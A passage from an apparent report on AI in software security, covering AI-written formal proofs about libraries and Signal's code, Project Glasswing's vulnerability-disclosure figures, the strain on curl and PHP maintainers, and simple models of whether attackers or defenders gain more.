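| zstd | 50,891 | 30.3% | 90.4% |
| varnish | 120,139 | 0.7% | 71.7% |

The 22.1% probably understates how much code the proofs cover, because it counts only functions named in the harness. A single call to a function that opens a file may run a large part of the library. The figure also overstates coverage in one way, because a harness can call every function but in only one order. Even the 100% for cgif therefore does not rule out a flaw like the one in the example.

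The new harnesses have to allow every legal order of function calls and exclude the others, because misusing the library, for example by reading from a stream after closing it, would cause crashes that are not the library's fault. For the example library, input bytes determine whether to open, read or close, and how much to read. The harness tracks whether a stream is open and skips any read attempted when none is open.

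The agents wrote the ordering rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. One rule for this library is

¬*read* **W** *open* ∧ **G**(*close* → **X**(¬*read* **W** *open*))

The first part means that no read happens before the first open. In the second part, **G** means "always" and **X** means "from the next call on", so after every close, no read happens until the next open. The researchers found 234 such rules across the 29 libraries. Two libraries needed none, because their functions do not depend on earlier calls.

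Proving that the new harnesses never fail will be harder. An agent can follow the program from beginning to end when the sequence of calls is fixed, but for sequences of any length it has to find an invariant for the library's stored data and show that every function preserves it. In the example, the invariant is that the position never exceeds the length of the stream. The faulty function breaks it on the second read, which moves the position to 80 in a stream of 64 bytes, so the attempted proof would expose the flaw.

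Lim and colleagues have not completed these proofs. They published the harnesses as a challenge for others, and left out two encryption libraries, OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, because each has more than 2,000 functions and nobody could properly review a harness that large. Review is necessary because a harness that wrongly excludes a legal order would make the proof miss flaws. The researchers have already found new bugs by using the new harnesses for ordinary fuzzing.

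### Proofs about a copy of the program

Keles (2026) observes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people mean many different things by "formally verified". One of the most important differences is whether the proof is about the program itself or a description of it.

In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 agents translate CPython's functions into Lean line by line. The agents tested each translation against the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it, and a second agent then had to approve the work. By November 2026 the project had covered 16% of CPython, with 4,071 approved functions and 613,318 lines of Lean. The theorems are about the Lean translations, so CPython's C code could still behave differently from its translation on an untested input.

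Even so, the project produced 418 bug reports. Most of the bugs were small, but about 55 allowed ordinary Python code to crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory. Andrews and Zhang explain that whoever writes a proof must state what a function does in odd cases, such as when an object changes a dictionary during a search for that object.

A much smaller effort had a similar outcome. Boris Cherny, who leads work on Claude Code at Anthropic, used a couple of short prompts to have Opus 5.5 describe one of the company's programming toolkits in Lean, and got 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus consider the bugs real and the method a very good way to find them, but note that it does not prove the toolkit correct.

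Researchers can close this gap by proving that the description matches the code. *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes how software developers used Rocq to study a rule that should stop users of the Monad blockchain from spending money they need for fees. The developers found the first mistake while working from a design document, before anyone had written the program. Their first proof was about a model of the rule, and they later proved that the C++ function does the same thing as the model.

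### Signal's encryption

In April 2026, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the organisation that develops Lean announced Signal Shot at a workshop in Paris. *Software Verification in Lean* (Bhargavan, 2026) describes it as a community challenge to verify the software behind Signal, the encrypted messaging service. The plan was to translate Signal's Rust code into Lean and prove that the translation was correct and secure.

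In November 2026, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind published *AlphaProof Code*, which contains finished proofs about the same software. They worked directly with the AArch64 machine code of libsignal, the main implementation of Signal's protocol, so they did not have to trust the compiler or a translation from Rust. Most phones run AArch64 code. An agent wrote the specifications with human guidance, and a team of other agents then wrote the proofs without help. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel had checked it against the approved specification.

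The proofs cover how two people's devices agree on a secret key and keep changing it during a conversation. They show, among other things, that each side is talking to the right person, that someone who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages, and that a conversation can become secure again after such a theft. A failure of any of these properties would be a logic flaw, which a fuzzer would not detect.

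Agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on specifications and a processor model that people have to trust, totalling about 26,000 lines. Reviewing 26,000 lines is much easier than reviewing 6.5 million, but a subtle mistake could still be hard to find. Succinct needed dozens of rounds of review for a much shorter set of statements.

Chaudhuri and colleagues say these are the first proofs to connect the security of a widely used encryption protocol with the unmodified code that implements it. The work shows that AI-written proofs can rule out much more than crashes if people are willing to specify what they want. The proofs do not cover some things that could go wrong in a messaging app, such as a flaw in the code that displays photographs.

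### Ordinary computers and Rust's standard library

Most computers use x86 or ARM processors, not RISC-V, and most Linux programs use a C library called glibc, whereas Anthropic and Theorem used a simpler one called musl. Leip reports that a plain C program with glibc on x86 runs about ten times as many distinct instructions before it reaches the programmer's own code. Some of these instructions belong to a function that compares two pieces of text. The musl version of this function has 14 instructions and 4 jumps. The glibc version used on Zellic's computer has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, because its developers had optimised it for that type of processor.

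Zellic and its partner V12 started work in September 2026, using AI models guided by experts, and published their first complete proof about such a program six weeks later. The proof shows that every run that reaches the programmer's code ends in a specified way. A run may still crash during start-up, but the proof also establishes limits on what the program can do before the crash, including what it can print.

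The proof assumes one particular model of processor, an operating system that never refuses memory requests, and no outside interference. Like the RISC-V programs, this program is statically linked and single-threaded. Zellic calls the release a research preview and plans to publish more results. The release shows that such proofs are possible on ordinary hardware, but not yet that anyone can produce them for a hundred libraries.

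Amazon Web Services has concentrated on code that many programs share. In November 2024 it launched a contest with the Rust Foundation to verify Rust's standard library, according to the Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering*. The library contains unsafe code, and a mistake there could affect programs that contain no unsafe code of their own.

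*Verifying the Rust Standard Library* lists several problems the project has not solved. One is generic functions, which work with many types of data, so a proof about a list of numbers may not apply to a list of names. Another is code whose parts run at the same time. Work in the contest therefore continues on proofs of individual parts of the library, and no proof yet covers all of it.

In *Hardening Linux's C Code*, Klaus (2026) reports that the company Runtime Verification did similar work on the Linux kernel. It chose parsers and decoders because they handle untrusted data, and used both a fuzzer and a proof assistant. The company found a defect in the kernel's C code and helped fix it.

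### Benchmarks for verified code

Benchmarks for verified code usually give a model a specification and ask for a program or proof that meets it. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a benchmark the company built. Theorem compared the results with a trend from METR, a research organisation that measures AI models by how long the tasks they complete would take a skilled person. Theorem concluded that models' ability to produce verified software was improving faster than expected and appeared to be catching up with their ability to write ordinary software.

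Theorem's business depends on this conclusion, but the later proofs for 123 libraries and for libsignal support it better than a benchmark could, because they involve real programs that were not designed for testing. A benchmark that supplies a correct specification also leaves out the hardest part of the work, which is deciding what the program is supposed to do.

### Cost, upkeep and use

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that is often part of a word. If a line of Rocq takes ten tokens, which is only a guess, a proof of 600,000 lines takes 6 million tokens, and the companies also charge for the agent's failed attempts and everything it reads. Lim and colleagues put lower token costs first among the improvements the method needs before verification can become as routine as fuzzing. A fuzzer needs no language model once it has a harness.

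Reusing proofs would reduce the work. Statically linked programs contain many of the same functions, such as those that copy text or reserve memory, so proving the same facts about them for each program is wasteful. Lim and colleagues also want to share proofs between libraries that depend on the same code. Zellic is designing its method for reuse, which could make its slow work on glibc's start-up code worthwhile, since so many Linux programs run it.

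Proofs about machine code also need upkeep, because each applies to one compiled program. When a developer changes a line of source code, the compiler produces different instructions, and parts of the proof may no longer apply. A new compiler version can have the same effect even if the source code hasn't changed.

*SafeJIT* (2026) gives some idea of how large this task is. The paper describes an engine that translates programs into machine code while they run, with proofs for both RISC-V and x86. The engine has about 6,500 lines of C and 485,000 lines of Lean, or 75 lines of proof for each line of C. An earlier version had a ratio of 45 to 1, and the proof grew fastest when the developers added features to make the engine's output run faster. Code tuned for speed therefore seems likely to take more work to verify.

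The same project also shows how to limit the work. Its developers compiled each part that generates code as a separate function with its own proof. When they change one function, Lean mostly has to recheck only that function's proof. Existing libraries are seldom structured this way, but agents can do much of the updating, as they did for liblzma whenever people revised a specification.

Few people are likely to be running the exact programs that Anthropic and Theorem verified. Most systems use different processors and load libraries dynamically, which means that a program loads a shared copy of each library when it starts. Much of the proof's reasoning should still apply, because the C code is largely the same, but the RISC-V proof does not cover the separate x86 code in libraries such as glibc. For now, users probably benefit most from fixes for the flaws that the agents found, provided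 that maintainers accept the fixes and users install them.

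## From a reported flaw to an installed fix

A flaw remains dangerous until someone writes a correct patch, the maintainers release it and users install it. AI has sped up discovery much more than any of these later steps. The best evidence is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, because the company publishes how many of the project's findings have reached each stage.

### Project Glasswing's numbers

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could repair their software before similar models became widely available. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in June. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and reports flaws to their maintainers. Detailed figures are public only for this open-source work.

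According to Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), its models had produced 37,966 candidates by 2 November 2026. A candidate is a suspected flaw that has yet to be checked when the model produces it. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 6,009 valid. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, who had released patches for 629.

Outside firms had checked 1,862 of the 5,087 reports, and Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly, without that review. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic put the number of direct reports at nearly 5,000, all to maintainers who had asked to receive everything in bulk. *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the count then fell because many of the reported flaws were duplicates of Anthropic's other findings. Maintainers had therefore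 probably received more than a thousand duplicates.

The 1,862 findings reported after review did not include another 4,147 that the firms had judged valid. Some of these were already known, and Anthropic says it has lacked the capacity to report many of the others.

The May figures below come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) and Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026), which preserves the dashboard's text from that time.

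| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Between the two dates, the number of reported flaws grew by about 149 a week and the number of patches by about 23. By November, 4,458 reported flaws had no known patch. At 23 a week, maintainers would need almost four years to patch them, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws. This is only an illustration, since maintainers may speed up and will decide not to fix some flaws.

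After the May update, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that it was strange that so few flaws had patches, and he criticised Anthropic for withholding details. Anthropic had given three explanations: most reports were still within the 90 days it allows for a fix, it was probably overlooking some patches that maintainers had released unannounced, and maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly.

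The 90-day explanation is much weaker now. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of those 1,596 flaws would still have been unpatched more than five months later. Some of the 967 may be duplicates or flaws that maintainers fixed quietly, but many are probably unpatched because maintainers are overloaded.

### What the 94.2% validity rate covers

Anthropic says that 6,009 of the 6,376 reviewed findings (94.2%) were valid. The reviewed findings are a sixth of all candidates and are not a random sample, because Anthropic prioritises those that look most serious. Nobody knows how many of the other 31,590 candidates are valid.

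A finding counts as valid if the firm concludes that the flaw exists. This includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for instance because the code is hard to reach. Suppose the firm reviews 100 findings about the image library and confirms 94. If 20 of these were already known and another 10 are in a test tool that no user runs, the share of valid findings is still 94%, but the maintainers have only 64 new flaws worth fixing.

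The rate also doesn't measure how serious the flaws are. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They confirmed that 1,587 were real but agreed with the rating for only 1,094, or 62% of those checked. Inflated ratings make it harder for maintainers to decide what to fix first.

### VulnCheck's criticism

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) argues that the results fall short of Anthropic's announcements. It counts only 217 fixed flaws, 15 more than in September. It also attributes 442 CVE records to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total. VulnCheck knows of only two of these that attackers have exploited.

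VulnCheck arrived at 217 by counting the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, which lists findings individually but hides most details until a disclosure period ends. The dashboard's 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) compares the two sources and treats the 217 as part of the 629. The 629 is therefore the better count of patches, though it is still small beside the 5,087 reports. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain its sharp tone but does not make its numbers wrong.

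The ledger's duplicates rose from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November. Anthropic uses that label when two of its own findings turn out to be the same flaw, so the rise is a sign of poor sorting at Anthropic, which wastes maintainers' time. VulnCheck also seems to have misread the rise as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited.

The low number of exploited flaws, two of the 442, is hard to interpret. At the 1.3% rate that VulnCheck found for AI-discovered flaws in general, we would expect about six, so the difference could easily be chance. The number could also be low because the flaws were of little use to attackers, or because maintainers fixed them in time.

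These counts exclude the flaws that Glasswing's partners fix in their own software. By May the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. The dashboard therefore understates the project's total repairs, but nobody outside the project can tell by how much.

Companies can also fix flaws faster than volunteers. Anthropic reported that users of its commercial scanner had patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, and attributed the speed largely to users repairing their own code. Open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers, who first have to deal with a stranger's report.

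### The load on curl

In September 2025, curl's security team had seven members and received three or four reports a week (Stenberg, 2025, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*). A year later, it received about ten a day during one especially busy week, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 24 October 2026.

Stenberg (2026) says in *ignore the slop* that the invented reports that had plagued curl have almost disappeared since the spring. Maintainers can't ignore the newer reports, because they usually describe real problems. Most include a test that reproduces the fault, which used to take the reporter a lot of work to write, but the reports are often hundreds of lines long.

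In May, the team thought it might publish 55 CVE records in 2026. It had already published 45 when Stenberg gave up on that forecast in an email of 18 September. It published 24 more on 14 October, and his email of 5 December lists another 19 for the next release, which would bring the total to 88.

Most of these flaws were minor, but Anthropic found one that curl rated high severity. Stenberg (2026) reports in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the project had published only two others at that level since 2021. The curl team shortened its usual eight-week release cycle to six weeks to get the fix out sooner. Stenberg wrote in an email of 16 October that he also had to prepare 55 patches for three older versions of curl that some users still run.

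Because Anthropic had found such a serious flaw, curl joined the company's OSS Scanner, a free service that began in October. Projects that sign up receive reports that no person has reviewed. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, the service is meant for projects that already keep up with reports of serious flaws.

On 5 November, curl received 45 vulnerability reports in one email. Four days later, VulnCheck wrote that the project had rejected 19 of the 34 reports then public, confirmed six as low severity and left nine undecided. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, later gave verdicts on all 45:

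- Five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- 36 were ordinary bugs.
- Three were not bugs.
- One had the problem backwards, and its suggested change would have created the flaw it warned about.

The maintainers therefore concluded that 40 of the 45 reports did not describe vulnerabilities, but 41 still pointed to something worth fixing. Stenberg considers the reports high in quality but thinks they classify bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. The project had also recently tightened its definition of a vulnerability. Nobody had reviewed these reports before curl received them, so they do not directly test the 94.2% rate, but they show how much work unreviewed reports leave to the recipient, even when most are accurate.

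Some reports came with patches that were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work out the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open on 18 November. When Anthropic sent another 25 findings in early December, the team postponed them until after its next release.

### Less secrecy for minor flaws

Coordinated disclosure works best if nobody else finds the flaw while the maintainers prepare a patch, but someone else is more likely to find it when many researchers use the same AI models. In May 2026, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said the kernel's private security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because people were reporting the same flaws with the same tools. The OpenSSL team said the reports and enquiries it received each month had risen from about nine to about 70. Both accounts appear in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*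 (Poireault, 2026).

On 26 October, curl began sending low- and medium-severity flaws straight to its public bug tracker, keeping only high- and critical-severity flaws secret. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that more than 90% of recent submissions were below high severity. He acknowledges that attackers will have slightly longer to use the minor flaws, but hopes that more people will help to assess and fix them.

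Public review might also catch incomplete fixes earlier. Stenberg says that whenever curl announces new vulnerabilities, many researchers immediately use AI to look for similar mistakes and for gaps in the patches. He would like them to do this before the release.

The curl team is turning down reports that depend on combinations of settings nobody is likely to use. Dismissing all minor flaws would save more time, but the CVE Program lets reporters appeal, so if curl refused a record for a real vulnerability, someone else could issue it.

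### PHP's emergency fixes

Volunteers' time was only part of the problem at PHP, which runs roughly 70% of the websites whose server-side language is known. On 21 October 2026, the project fixed two critical flaws that could let a stranger run code on a web server. Its developers had seen the first signs of one of them two years earlier.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains the delay. In 2024, while fixing a problem from an outside audit, a developer noticed that PHP might corrupt its own memory if a request ran out of memory at a particular moment. Nobody knew how to exploit this, and every possible repair had a serious drawback, such as breaking existing programs or forcing changes to many third-party extensions.

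The security team decided by consensus and could not agree on a fix. Few people knew this part of PHP well enough to help, and those who did had other duties. Work stopped and restarted for months. The Foundation calls the delay a "structural failure", and the team is now moving to majority decisions.

The search for an attack went much faster once researchers used AI. Calif began its audit on 30 July 2026 and reported a working attack 12 days later, on 11 August. OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day, and the security company Wiz followed on 24 August. The release came on 21 October, 71 days after Calif's report, although the Foundation had made it the top priority and people eventually worked through weekends and around the clock. Since three groups had found the same cause within two weeks, attackers might well find it too.

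PHP's maintainers had planned the release for 22 October but brought it forward after the flaws' identifiers began circulating online on 20 October, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026). InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon had recorded an attempt to exploit PHP four days before the patches came out. That was three days before the identifiers spread, so the attacker had either found the flaw independently or learned of it some other way.

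Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* that another PHP flaw became public two days after the October release. PHP left it for the regular November update because the flaw required an unusual combination of settings and application code. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that the November update fixed seven critical flaws, one of them caused by an incomplete October patch.

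Between 1 July and the October release, the security team also published 15 CVE records and worked through more than 100 reports that turned out to be invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

### What the coalitions have delivered

Companies and foundations announced at least five joint efforts to repair open-source software over about two months in 2026. Lightwell, run by Red Hat and its parent company IBM, has the clearest results so far. By October it had fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in widely used Java libraries, according to *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026).

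Lightwell mainly helps large organisations that cannot easily move to the newest version of a library. A customer of its premium service reports a flaw in the version it uses. Red Hat's engineers then write a fix for that version, check with the library's maintainers that the fix is technically acceptable, and send the customer a finished package. The customer still has to install it. The figure of 400 counts repaired flaws, so it does not measure how many systems run the repaired versions.

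IBM and Red Hat say they have committed $5 billion and 20,000 engineers to the effort, and several large banks are early customers. Most open-source projects have far fewer resources.

Public information about two other coalitions, Athena and Akrites, has so far covered their plans more than completed repairs. Chainguard, a company that supplies secured open-source software, unveiled Athena in mid-June. Chainguard's security chief said banks had asked for help because AI models were finding flaws that the banks were not equipped to fix. The Linux Foundation announced Akrites at the end of June and planned to start it in September. The US government's Gold Eagle programme, launched in July, is also meant to coordinate reports and patches.

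PHP's experience suggests that paying specialists to finish repairs may help more than paying for further searches for flaws. The PHP Foundation says that without its funding, several people could not have worked on the October fixes full time. Automatic repair may eventually reduce the need for specialists, but patches that pass every test can still be wrong. The Open Source Security Foundation therefore tells developers to have a person review every AI-written patch (OpenSSF, 2026).

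### Time to patch and time to attack

Software companies conventionally give maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing its details. If a patch arrives sooner, they wait about 45 more days so users can install it. Attackers may not need to wait for the details, since the patch shows where the flaw was.

Measurements of how long repairs and attacks take start and stop at different points, so it is important to see what each one covers.

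| What the figure measures | Time |
|---|---|
| Average time to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic in May 2026 | 2 weeks |
| Calif's report of the PHP flaw to PHP's release of a patch | 71 days |
| Typical time to patch an exploited vulnerability, according to the credit-rating company Moody's in October 2026 | 3 months |
| Publication of the BeyondTrust flaw to the first known exploitation | Within 4 days |
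| Amazon's first recorded attempt to exploit PHP, relative to the patch | 4 days before |

Anthropic's two-week average is probably too low. It covers only flaws that have been patched, and in May those were just 75 of the 530 serious flaws the company had reported. The easiest repairs tend to come first, so the average should rise as maintainers finish the harder ones. It also leaves out the time users take to install a patch, and they remain exposed until they do.

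The Moody's figure comes from an October headline in Infosecurity Magazine. The two attack times show that a user who takes three months to install a patch can be far too late. Both are well-known cases, so they do not show how quickly attackers act on a typical flaw, and attackers never exploit most flaws.

In the PHP case, a server whose owner installed the patch on the day of its release had been exposed for at least four days after the first recorded attempt. A server updated three months later would have been exposed for more than 90 days. PHP's maintainers could have prevented the first four days of exposure by working faster, but only the server's owner could have prevented the rest.

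Installing a patch can be complicated. InfoQ reports that on the day PHP released its repaired version, server operators had to work out whether they used PHP, where to get the new version and how to confirm they had it. OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) says companies that include open-source code in their products share responsibility for passing fixes on, because the original developers do not control those products.

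The growing number of patches adds to this work, since organisations often test updates for problems before installing them. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches. Anthropic recommends testing and installing patches faster, and using measures that do not depend on any one patch, such as safer default settings, a second login step and detailed logs.

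### Devices that nobody updates

Some devices will never get a fix. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices, that could let an attacker set up a convincing fake version of a bank's website. The library's developers have patched the flaw, but a device is protected only if its maker includes the new version in an update and the device installs it.

Suppose the maker of a home security camera that contains the library stops issuing updates after three years. If the owner keeps the camera for ten years, any flaw discovered in the last seven will stay in it. Each time researchers publish another flaw in the library, newer cameras get a fix, but attackers learn another possible way into the old one. More searching for flaws can therefore make an unsupported device less safe, even though it makes the library safer.

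Websites can have the same problem. PHP's October release fixed versions 8.2 to 8.5, and the project no longer issues security updates for older ones. Site owners still running version 8.1 have to upgrade, which may mean rewriting parts of the site. The owner of an abandoned camera can only disconnect it from the internet, keep it on a separate network or replace it.

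## Whether defenders or attackers gain more from AI

Attackers and defenders both gain from AI, and which side gains more depends partly on what one measures. PeckShield, a blockchain security company, recorded 16 hacks of cryptocurrency projects in January 2026 and a record 50 in August, according to zkSecurity's *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap*. But August's losses, $136 million, were about half of July's, so hacks had become more frequent while the average loss per hack had fallen. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several ways to measure the balance, such as the damage done or the difficulty of attacking, and argues that deciding which side is ahead is probably less useful than finding ways to help defenders.

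### A hundred flaws

Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* gives the best-known argument for the attackers' advantage, which is that they need only one good flaw while defenders must find them all. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and its maintainers remove each one with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that none remains is

0.95<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.006

or about 0.6%. On average, five remain. To have even a 50% chance of removing them all, the maintainers would need to remove each flaw with a probability of 0.993.

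Aas (2026), writing for a project that promotes memory-safe languages, guesses that AI could let software projects with enough money and motivation remove up to 95% of their existing vulnerabilities by the end of 2026.

However, the 0.6% is the chance that the code has no flaws, and an attacker still has to find one of any that remain. An attacker who has a one in two chance of finding each remaining flaw has a 1 − 0.975<sup>100</sup>, or 92%, chance of finding at least one. For a weaker attacker with a one in ten chance of finding each, the figure is 39%. Before the clean-up, even the weaker attacker would almost certainly have found one. Removing 95% of the flaws therefore helps a lot against weak attackers and much less against strong ones.

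An attacker may also need more than one flaw. Mozilla notes that many of the flaws AI found in Firefox were sandbox escapes, which are useful only to an attacker who has already taken over the confined process that displays a web page. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes break-ins as having an "OR-of-ANDs" structure, meaning that the attacker can choose any path but every step on it has to work. Suppose 80 of the 100 flaws give an attacker a foothold and the other 20 allow a sandbox escape. After the same clean-up, the stronger attacker finds a foothold 87% of the time and an escape 40% of the time, but finds both only about a third of the time.

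An attacker who runs the same AI model in the same way as the maintainers may miss the five remaining flaws too. But small changes in how people use a model can reveal many more flaws. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026) describes how Yan Shoshitaishvili and undergraduates at Arizona State University searched the Linux kernel with older GPT models and found about 300 flaws. They found about 600 when they organised the models' work in a way that resembled Anthropic's, and about 1,000 when they also trained the models on the properties of past vulnerabilities. These are the team's own counts, because it could not report the flaws as fast as it found them. AISLE similarly found flaws in curl after two leading companies' tools had found nothing more.

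Defenders can search a program for flaws before release, when nobody outside has a copy, and they have its source code and tests. Attackers can also read the source of open-source programs, and Anthropic's Windows experiments showed that models can work without source code. The advantage of searching first also fades over time, because attackers can search the same release again with a newer model. zkSecurity, which audits cryptographic software and sells an AI auditing tool, considers a three-year-old audit almost worthless in most cases, even if the code has not changed.

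### Layers of defence

Most organisations do not depend on one program being free of flaws. They also have firewalls, passwords, restricted permissions and staff who look for intruders. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, calculated how such layers would hold up against very many AI attackers. If there are *n* defences, each of which fails with probability *p*, and attackers make *N* independent attempts, the chance that at least one attempt gets through everything is

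1 − (1 − *p*<sup>*n*</sup>)<sup>*N*</sup>

If attackers must get past all ten of a system's weak defences, and each fails 43% of the time, five attempts have about a 0.1% chance of success. If AI lets attackers make five million attempts instead, adding 17 defences of the same quality brings the chance back to about 0.1%. Each added defence cuts the attackers' chances by more than half, so the number of defences needed grows much more slowly than the number of attempts.

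This works only if the defences fail independently. An attacker who steals an administrator's password, for example, could switch off the firewall, the alarms and the permission checks at once. Twenty-seven defences that share no such weakness would be hard to build.

Lohn also considers attackers who learn, so that a defence stays broken once they get through it. Layers of defence then only delay the attacker, and someone has to notice the attack in time. Suppose there are 15 defences, each takes about 20 attempts to break, and the defenders have a 5% chance of noticing each attempt. When they notice one, they remove the attacker and repair the broken defences. Even with 100,000 attackers, the chance that anyone gets through all 15 is just under 5%. But if the chance of noticing an attempt falls to 2.5%, about 70 of the 100,000 get through, by the same formula.

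The models that broke into AISI's simulated company network benefited greatly from AISI's choice to leave it unmonitored, since they could fail as often as they liked. For an organisation facing persistent AI attackers, better monitoring may therefore help more than another round of bug fixing.

### When both sides search harder

AI makes searching cheaper for everyone, so a useful question is what happens when attackers and defenders both search more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, built a simple model of this. A program has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, each at random. A flaw is a zero-day for the attacker only if the defender has missed it, so the attacker can expect

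*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

zero-days. With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

| Flaws found by each side | Zero-days the attacker can expect |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 95 | 4.75 |
| 100 | 0 |

When both sides search more for flaws, the attacker benefits at first because they mostly find different ones. Once each side has found more than half the flaws, further searching helps the defender, who has already found most of what the attacker finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe see the same pattern in ground invasions, where a small defending army leaves gaps in a long front but a large one can cover all of it.

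The model is compatible with the argument that an attacker needs only one flaw, because an attacker can have fewer zero-days and still have enough. When each side finds 95 flaws, the attacker has far fewer zero-days than at the peak but almost certainly still has at least one. The drop matters less to an attacker who wants to break into one system once than to a spy agency that needs a steady supply.

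Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better, and they suggested in 2019 that automated tools might have this effect. They also assume that nobody adds new flaws during the search and that a flaw is harmless once the defender finds it. The last assumption is far from true at present. By November 2026, maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. If each side found 95 of 100 flaws but the defender patched only 12% of those it found, the attacker would have about 84 flaws to use. Defenders reach the favourable part of the table only by repairing the flaws they find.

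*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that the result matters only if companies invest in defence. Some will not or cannot. Aas expects nearly all projects without the means or motivation for a thorough AI audit to be extremely vulnerable and to become trivial to attack. Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, expects AI defences to benefit mainly the customers of big technology platforms and a "security one percent" with large budgets. Industrial equipment, medical devices and home routers mostly fall outside that protection, so AI could make a small company's router more dangerous while making Chrome safer.

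### Whether flaws run out

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model depends on a finite stock of flaws that searching can exhaust. About two decades ago, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla looked for evidence of this in public vulnerability records and found very little. If searching uses up the flaws in a version of a program, people should find fewer as that version ages. Rescorla grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, and found a clear decline only for 1999. An analysis of all the records together, which tends to exaggerate any decline, suggested that half of a program's flaws would be found in roughly three years (Rescorla gives 2.5 years in one place and about 3.5 in another, while the fitted curve implies 2.8).

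This led Rescorla to question whether people should report flaws at all. Publishing a flaw lets attackers use it against everyone who has not installed the patch. Keeping quiet does harm only if an attacker later finds the same flaw. Reporting therefore reduces the total harm only if

*p* × (*C*<sub>private</sub> + *C*<sub>public</sub>) > *C*<sub>public</sub>

where *p* is the probability that an attacker would find the flaw independently, *C*<sub>private</sub> is the harm that attackers do while only they know about it, and *C*<sub>public</sub> is the harm after publication. If secret attacks would add 20% to the harm, *p* has to be more than 1/1.2, or 83%. If flaws are so plentiful that two people rarely find the same one, reporting does more harm than good.

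Ozment (2005) replied with data from OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, showing that the rate of vulnerability reports in old code was falling. A later analysis of more data confirmed the decline but found that it started later and was slower than Ozment first estimated. So searching does seem to deplete flaws in at least some code, though it took years when people did the searching.

The best-known figures on how often two parties find the same flaw come from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017), a study by the US research organisation RAND. It analysed 207 exploits that a private research group had held between 2002 and 2016. The underlying flaws remained publicly unknown for an average of 6.9 years. A quarter became public within about 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Other people found and published 5.7% of the group's secret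 flaws in a typical year, 0.87% in a typical 90-day period, and 40% over the whole 14 years.

If these rates were typical, a defender who fixed a flaw would seldom take it away from an attacker who already had it. But Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the collection was small and possibly unusual. The collection also shows how often secret flaws became public, not how often a second secret group found them.

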